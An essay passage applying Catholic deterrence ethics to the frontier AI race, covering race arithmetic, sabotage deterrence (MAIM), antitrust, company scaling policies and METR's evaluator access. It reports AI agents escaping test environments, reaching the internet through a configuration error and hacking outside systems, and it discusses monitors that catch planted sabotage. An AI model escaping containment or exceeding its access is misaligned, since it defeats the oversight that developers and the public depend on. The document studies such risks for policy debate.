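The people who do the work have to consider whether they are complicit. Catholic moral theology distinguishes formal cooperation, in which a helper shares a wrongdoer's purpose, from material cooperation, in which the helper contributes without sharing it. Formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation may be permissible if the help is remote enough or the reason serious enough. An officer on a missile submarine who means to obey an order to destroy a city shares the intention to destroy it. An AI researcher contributes to a risk that nobody intends, and so does not automatically have to resign. But the excuse that someone else would take the job is weak, because nearly everyone can use it.

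Camosy calls the structures these people work in "coercive". Coercion would reduce a conscript's blame, but a well-paid engineer can usually leave. One Anthropic employee resigned in September 2026 with a public warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought the resignation had helped bring the safety debate to public attention that week, and the chief executives called for a slowdown a few days later. Amodei had other reasons for his essay, including an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies. Still, the employee may have done more for safety by leaving than by staying.

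The nuclear balance was fairly stable because each side could absorb an attack and still retaliate, so neither had to win. A race for a decisive lead in AI may never reach such a balance. Bauschard cites a warning in a 2025 report that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". But he doubts that having the best model brings military dominance, since an army still needs factories, minerals and trained units. A country that is behind in AI can also still retaliate with its missile submarines, unless AI makes it possible to find them.

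If a lead matters as much as Amodei thinks, losing the race would be terrible, but getting close to winning it could provoke a war. If Bauschard's doubts are right, both dangers are smaller, and there is less reason to take risks to stay ahead.

Unlike a warhead, which is useful only as a deterrent, AI also does a great deal of good. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has reason to think that people die when progress is delayed. Suppose AI will eventually save five million lives a year and a slowdown postpones this by two years, so that ten million people die as a result. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about eight billion. Counting only people now alive, the slowdown would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. It would lower the chance that much only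 if researchers used the time well. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the amount of time matters even if AI systems do most of the safety research.

The benefits of AI are a better reason for somebody to build it than for a particular company to build it first, because a cure helps patients just as much whichever company's model produced it.

### When a careful company makes things worse

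Suppose a careless company would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it had no competitor. A careful company, whose system would carry a 10 percent risk, is deciding whether to compete. It has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system affects the risk. If it enters, the risk is the average of 20 and 10 percent, or 15 percent, so entering lowers the risk by 5 percentage points.

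But the extra competition may make both companies hurry. If that adds 3 points to each risk, the average is 18 percent and entering still helps. If it adds 7 points, the average is 22 percent and the careful company should have stayed out. The break-even point is 5 points. More generally, entering helps only if p × (r − c) is larger than h, where p is the careful company's chance of finishing first, r is the rival's risk, c is the careful company's own risk, and h is the number of points that hurrying adds to each risk.

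The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Risk if the careful company stays out | Risk if it enters |
|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 20% | 15% |
| Hurry adds 7 points to both risks | 20% | 22% |
| The careful company's real risk is 18% | 20% | 19% |
| The rival copies its safety methods, and the rival's risk falls to 16% | 20% | 13% |
| There is only an even chance that the rival would build anything | 10% | 12.5% |
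| The second system also goes into use, and each can cause a catastrophe independently | 20% | 28% |

People dispute all of these quantities, especially the effect of hurrying. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". But he thinks a careful company also makes its rivals safer, because they adopt its published methods and have to match its practices to recruit good staff. He calls this a race to the top, and he denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues instead that these researchers significantly sped up AI from the beginning and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so.

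The history supports both sides to some extent. By Anthropic's own account, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. This caution did not prevent the race, which OpenAI set off by releasing ChatGPT that November. But some of Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descended. Nobody knows how much later the race would have started without those founders.

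The chance that a careful company wins is easier to estimate, but it is tied to how much the company speeds up its rivals. A company that stays well behind hardly speeds anyone up, but it also has little chance of finishing first. As it gains on the leader, it becomes more likely to win and makes others hurry more.

Each company also estimates how careful it is, and it has more incentive to get that estimate wrong than any other. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei admits that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic.

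More than one company can make this argument. If a second careful company with a 10 percent risk joins, and all three have an equal chance of winning, the average risk falls from 15 percent to about 13.3. That is a reduction of less than 2 points, and the newcomer increases the overall risk if its entry makes the companies hurry enough to cancel out more than that reduction. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Elon Musk presented his own AI company as a safer choice than either. They may all have been sincere, but each new company added another competitor to the race.

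### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A government that fears a rival's AI can also try to stop the rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

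One argument is that if a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, its rivals are at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The rivals therefore have a strong motive to sabotage the project before it is finished, by cyberattack or, if that fails, by bombing data centres. A state that expects this has a reason not to try for a decisive lead.

This threat is much easier to defend morally than the threat to destroy a city. Disabling a computer need not kill anyone, and the three want governments to put large data centres far from cities so that an attack would spare civilians. Grisez held that a father may threaten to shoot a kidnapper because he may rightly do so, and by the same reasoning a government might threaten sabotage that it could rightly carry out. But bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, and that risk would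 make even a well-aimed attack disproportionate.

Knowing when to act is also harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. Radar can detect a missile launch, but officials would have to judge from spies' reports and electricity use whether an AI project was about to become dangerous. Edmund Walsh thought American leaders were entitled to strike first if they had sound evidence of a coming attack, and these officials would be in much the same position. If they were wrong, they would have attacked a country over a harmless project.

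*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium (a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy). That claim is too strong, because whether a stable balance exists depends on how well each side can see and sabotage the other's work. But the underlying worry about stability is sound. A state gains nothing by striking first under mutual assured destruction, whereas under MAIM it may gain by striking early, hiding its computers or moving them underground. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

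Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful task is to make those threats more stable. This is a good reply to critics who think governments can simply avoid sabotage. But deterrence works best if superintelligence requires an enormous data centre that satellites can photograph. If a better algorithm on scattered computers is enough, or if AI speeds up its own improvement so much that the last steps take weeks, rivals may not notice in time.

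*Does Superintelligence Scare You?*, a response from the interfaith group AI and Faith, prefers international cooperation but calls it complementary to the strategy. The two do overlap, because inspectors who could tell each government what the other was building would make mistaken attacks less likely, and governments that accepted inspectors would already have the beginnings of a treaty.

### Why it is hard to slow down together

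Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a July 2026 letter in which employees of the frontier companies wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Camosy and Axios both call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing even if it is sure that the others will hold back. But a company might prefer to hold back if the others did, and race only because it doesn't trust them. Inspections might be enough to solve that lack of trust, whereas a true prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties.

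The chief executives' statements that September suggest the second problem. On the 12th Amodei called for a slower pace, and within a day Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The profit motive suggests the first problem, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists it among the obstacles, along with competition from China and opposition from President Trump.

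Subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies on 18 September. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They claim that the companies agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", which made subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is the statements of 12 September, and they trace the coordination back to the employees' letter in July. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

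The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and American courts do not usually infer one just because competitors acted alike. But if there was an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and said that arguments against competition itself belonged in Congress. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, also appealed to safety, saying AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies controlled safety through private, self-serving agreements. Karpf, who has no stake in subscription prices, similarly questioned whether the industry should police itself.

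Antitrust law can discourage companies from cooperating even when it does not forbid them to. Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny might stop companies from testing models jointly or sharing safety information, even when this would clearly help. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting on safety. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the industry, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies. A law binding every company would address the plaintiffs' objection and much of Hawley's, because the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves. But in September Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation, and his administration wants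 American companies to outpace China.

An American law would not bind China. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei's plan tries to avoid giving China an advantage by letting the democracies slow down only by as much as their lead. Beyond that, he wants agreements with China, starting with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. He thinks joint testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles "while preserving each country's deterrent".

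Those treaties worked because both sides had enough missiles to retaliate, and neither had to accept being behind. If Amodei is right that a three-year lead is decisive, China has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps the United States in front. It might accept one if both governments came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other. Amodei says that by November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, while both were still building missiles.

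A company can also test how much restraint costs. In late November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and six weeks is a short delay, but investors did not punish the company for it.

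## What conditional acceptance of AI development would require

Anthropic delayed its next model voluntarily, so it can also decide by itself when to end the delay. The American bishops asked more of governments with nuclear weapons, accepting deterrence only on conditions that the public could compare with what those governments were doing. A parliament, a church or a company's own staff could judge AI development in the same way.

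### The bishops' criteria applied to AI

No church has translated the bishops' three criteria into a test for frontier AI. The version below is an adaptation made for comparison, and the bishops themselves might have rejected parts of it:

1. A developer may build dangerous AI only for a limited purpose that it has stated beforehand, such as protecting people from systems that others are building.
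2. It may build as much capability as that purpose needs, and may not seek dominance.
3. It must judge each new model by whether the model makes a safe way out of the race more likely.

A company that builds AI because it fears a worse rival has already stated a limited purpose for building it. That purpose would cover a model that helps hospitals repair their software before criminals break into it, or one that safety researchers need for their experiments. But general AI models are hard to limit to such uses, because training a model to repair software also makes it better at attacking software. A limited purpose would therefore restrict who may use a model, and for what, more than it would restrict training.

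A developer could also choose a purpose so broad that it excludes nothing. If the purpose is to obtain the benefits of AI, every new model serves it. A stricter test would require the developer to say, before training, which benefit needs a more capable model and why existing models cannot provide it.

Sufficiency is harder to apply. Suppose the best model available to criminals can find 60 of the 100 flaws in a bank's software. The bank needs a model that finds those 60, and perhaps some more for safety. If the criminals' model finds 80 a year later, the bank needs a better one, so the level of capability that is sufficient rises with the rival's, much as the sufficient number of warheads did. The criterion would still rule out trying to stay as far ahead as possible. A developer with a year's lead could use several months for testing and still have a sufficiently capable model.

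Disarmament was the way to end reliance on nuclear deterrence. Few people want to dismantle AI, so the equivalent would have to be either safety methods reliable enough that building advanced AI is no longer a gamble, or enforceable rules that let everyone slow down together. Developers could measure some of the progress toward these goals. If a company's monitors catch 90 percent of the sabotage attempts that testers plant in its current model's work, but only 70 percent with the next model, the company has moved further from safety, even if neither model has sabotaged anything on its own.

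A voluntary delay could also help if a company treated it as the kind of independent initiative the bishops recommended and invited its rivals to match it.

The churches' reviews of deterrence failed partly because nobody had agreed on how to measure progress or who would judge it. Conditional acceptance of AI development would require agreement on both before the work began.

### Two defaults

The criteria do not settle what should happen when nobody knows whether a developer is meeting them. Work could continue until someone shows that a condition has failed, which is a conditional permission, or stop until someone shows that the conditions have been met, which is a conditional prohibition.

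Suppose twenty experts examine a plan to train a new model. Eight think it is safe, five think it is dangerous, and seven cannot tell. Under a conditional permission, the developer goes ahead because most experts have not found that the plan fails a condition. Under a conditional prohibition, the developer waits because most have not found the plan safe. In both cases the outcome depends on the experts who cannot tell, and there may be many of them when a technology is new.

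The default also affects what a developer gains from producing evidence. A company with conditional permission can keep working while evaluators struggle to understand its systems, so it loses nothing if they take a long time. A company that needs approval first has a strong reason to make its evidence clear and to pay for research that would produce more, but it also has a reason to look for lenient evaluators.

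Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who teaches moral philosophy and advises the Vatican on AI, supports a prohibition of this kind. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he argues that nobody should develop superintelligence without both "a broad, verified scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and control it, and clear public consent. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets almost the same conditions. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

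Benanti also writes that an algorithm lacks the "divine spark" of human intelligence. Commenters rightly objected that this does not limit what AI could do, but his prohibition does not depend on a divine spark. A person who doubts that anyone has a soul can still want evidence of control before a company builds something much more capable than people.

Neither proposal would stop a hospital from using an existing model or most companies from improving theirs, but both leave much undecided. Benanti calls for binding international treaties and independent oversight without saying who would verify the scientific consensus or how many dissenting scientists would prevent one. He also does not say whose consent counts, and Americans cannot consent to a risk on behalf of Brazilians. If scientists never agree, the prohibition becomes permanent, whereas the concern with deterrence was that the churches'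 permission would never end.

A prohibition on superintelligence also needs a defined threshold. Without one, a developer could approach superintelligence through a dozen models, each only slightly more capable than the last, and reasonably deny each time that it had arrived. OpenAI's position, as set out by its head of global affairs in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), shows how this could happen. Lehane wrote that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", which is a conditional prohibition. But he also wrote that the company aims to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision. OpenAI therefore requires someone to show that the last step is safe before taking it, but allows the earlier steps until something goes wrong.

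### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide now

OpenAI describes its rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and Anthropic describes its rules in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

| Practice | Condition | Who judges | What outsiders can do | If rivals do not match it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety reviews | A model and its safeguards pass before moving to the next stage | OpenAI | Test the most capable models | In 2025 OpenAI reserved a right to relax its requirements | No end date |
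| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI deals with a security gap | OpenAI | Nothing that OpenAI had to wait for | No effect | After eleven days |
| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model meets OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI | Nothing that OpenAI had to wait for | No stated effect | When OpenAI is satisfied |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | The benefits of its models justify their risks | Two executives, sometimes with the board and a trust | Review some reports and publish comments | The main promise to delay lapses if Anthropic loses its lead | No end date, but Anthropic can revise it |
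| METR's access to Anthropic | None that stops work | METR assesses the risk and Anthropic decides | Publish, subject to redactions | Anthropic offered it unilaterally | When Anthropic withdraws it |
| The prohibition that Benanti and the Statement want | Scientific consensus on safety, and public consent | Not specified | Not specified | No effect | When both conditions are met |

OpenAI develops a model in three stages: research, use by its employees and release to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. This works like a conditional prohibition, since a model cannot advance until it passes. But OpenAI sets the test and decides whether the model has passed. Lehane acknowledged the general problem, writing that frontier laboratories "largely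 set their own rules" for managing these risks.

Some of OpenAI's conditions are definite. On 20 September 2026 its monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system becomes unavailable, the output of its frontier research models stops too. Whether a model has reached the internet is easier to check than any of the churches' conditions for deterrence.

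The September pause was the second in about five weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its safety rules. The 2025 version had allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

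The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That is better evidence of restraint than a pause in research, because a company gives up sales by withholding a model. Still, the two pauses and the decision to hold back Astra all dealt with faults in particular models or safeguards. A model could pass all of OpenAI's reviews and still make rivals hurry, which would count against it under the test of a safe way out.

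In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, it would like full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear power industries use, but it called these an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

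Anthropic moved the other way on one important point in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment in its earlier scaling policies not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy next.

If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve. This rule is sensible because the argument that a rival would be worse is the one a company is most likely to find too convincing.

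Anthropic still promises to delay development in certain circumstances. In one of them, it has or is about to have a model that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or that has dramatically sped up AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that the catastrophic risk was contained. This resembles the sufficiency criterion, since the company would use its lead to work on safety. But the promise applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

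Novak had complained that Moscow could take away America's permission for deterrence by refusing to negotiate. Under Anthropic's promise, a rival can have the opposite effect, because Anthropic no longer has a duty to wait once the rival catches up. The promise also does not apply when Anthropic is unsure how close its rivals are, so the work can continue then too. Another promise covers the case where all the relevant rivals have strong safety measures, but it too requires Anthropic to have strong evidence.

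The policy leaves the company free to pause in other circumstances, and it did so that November. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had delayed training and stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and said he hoped to formalise them. He wrote that he thought it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a condition, but he did not say what evidence would change the company's view, and nobody outside the company would decide whether such evidence existed.

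### What outside evaluators can do

In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive information.

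The first results came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out.

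METR had much better access to evidence than the American bishops did in 1983. The bishops asked the government about its targets and had to rely largely on its letters, while METR's staff could see the evidence for themselves. But the public still has to trust METR, and the redactions are hard to avoid while the AI race continues, because evidence that reveals more about how AI speeds up research could also be more useful to a rival.

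METR was helping to assess whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page on 10 February that this was becoming harder to rule out. The policy at the time had a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the comparable threshold now concerns replacing all its researchers or doubling the pace of AI progress. In July the company added that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress steady.

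Anthropic published these changes with its reasons, which may be good, since steady progress is less alarming than progress that accelerates itself. But the company was rewriting the test as its own models approached the threshold, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was improving the test or trying to avoid failing it.

METR also has no power to stop anything. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues in reply that bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. It also cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The piece was written a month before Anthropic announced the access, so it is a criticism of METR's position rather than the quality of its work, and a hard one to answer.

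Under Anthropic's scaling policy, other outside reviewers have similar limits. The company must obtain an external review when a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need. The trust can also request a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days and does not yet require the review to be finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

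### The companies' replies

Anthropic now calls fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid", and it has some evidence for this. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, it decided that reaching the threshold it had set for this ability did not justify those safeguards. A company that could never change such a condition would spend time and money guarding against the wrong danger.

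That is a reason to let conditions change, but the company need not be the one to change them. An independent panel could approve revisions, and a new condition could apply only to models whose training had not yet begun. A parliament could also fix the aim in law and let specialists revise the tests. For example, it could require that monitors reliably catch a model's attempts at sabotage, and let evaluators decide how to plant those attempts and how many the monitors must catch.

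Developers can also say that outsiders do not know enough. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, and it brought in evaluators partly to narrow this gap in knowledge. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. But METR reported that even with access, both its researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. If the people who know most are also unsure, their knowledge does not entitle them to decide alone how much risk everyone else should bear.

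The hardest reply to answer is that a strict rule binds only the companies that accept it. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, gives this as the company's reason for dropping its promise to pause. GovAI noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, though GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was rather negative.

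Anthropic may be right about what would happen, as the calculation about careful and careless companies showed. But it admitted in the same policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept its promise and added an exception that applied only if an independent evaluator agreed that a careless rival was about to overtake it. Instead, it is now obliged to wait only if it has clear evidence about its rivals. As in the debate over limited nuclear war, the outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof.

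The reply also does not apply to every condition. A company loses little by letting evaluators publish, stating a model's purpose or reporting accidents, so it can do these things whether or not its rivals do. Only conditions that would delay its work substantially or make its models much less capable need to depend on rivals meeting them too.

Governments could make the expensive conditions binding. Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework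 by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). This deadline does not commit the company to any particular speed.

Neither such a law nor Benanti's prohibition would bind Chinese companies unless China joined a treaty. In the meantime, a church that favoured the prohibition could advise its members not to work on superintelligence, as Matthiesen advised the workers at the Pantex plant, but its advice would probably have as little effect as his did.

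### Whether conditions make the race respectable

Sojourners complained in the 1980s that conditional acceptance had given governments moral cover for building more nuclear weapons. Critics of AI companies have a similar worry. SE Gyges thought that presenting METR as a real check on Anthropic looked suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Many of them now expected it to make some effort, but none that would interfere much with its business.

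The pauses and delays of that autumn are partial evidence against this. They involved a sacrifice, and a company that wanted only respectability could have published a policy and carried on, so it would be unfair to treat them as public relations.

But each company stopped itself and decided when to start again. On 18 November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the state says the company's AI agents escaped from test environments, EconoTimes reported. The state is asking a court to order safeguards, which METR has no power to do at Anthropic.

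The objection is also stronger against vague conditions than against specific, enforceable ones. A company that promises to take safety seriously improves its reputation without giving up anything in particular. If it promises that an outside body can stop a training run when monitors miss more than a tenth of planted sabotage attempts, it may have to stop at an inconvenient time, and everyone will know whether it did.

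The same is true of a church or government that grants the permission. Reagan's staff called the bishops' early draft consistent with American policy, and an AI developer could likewise call its work consistent with any permission that let it judge its own compliance.
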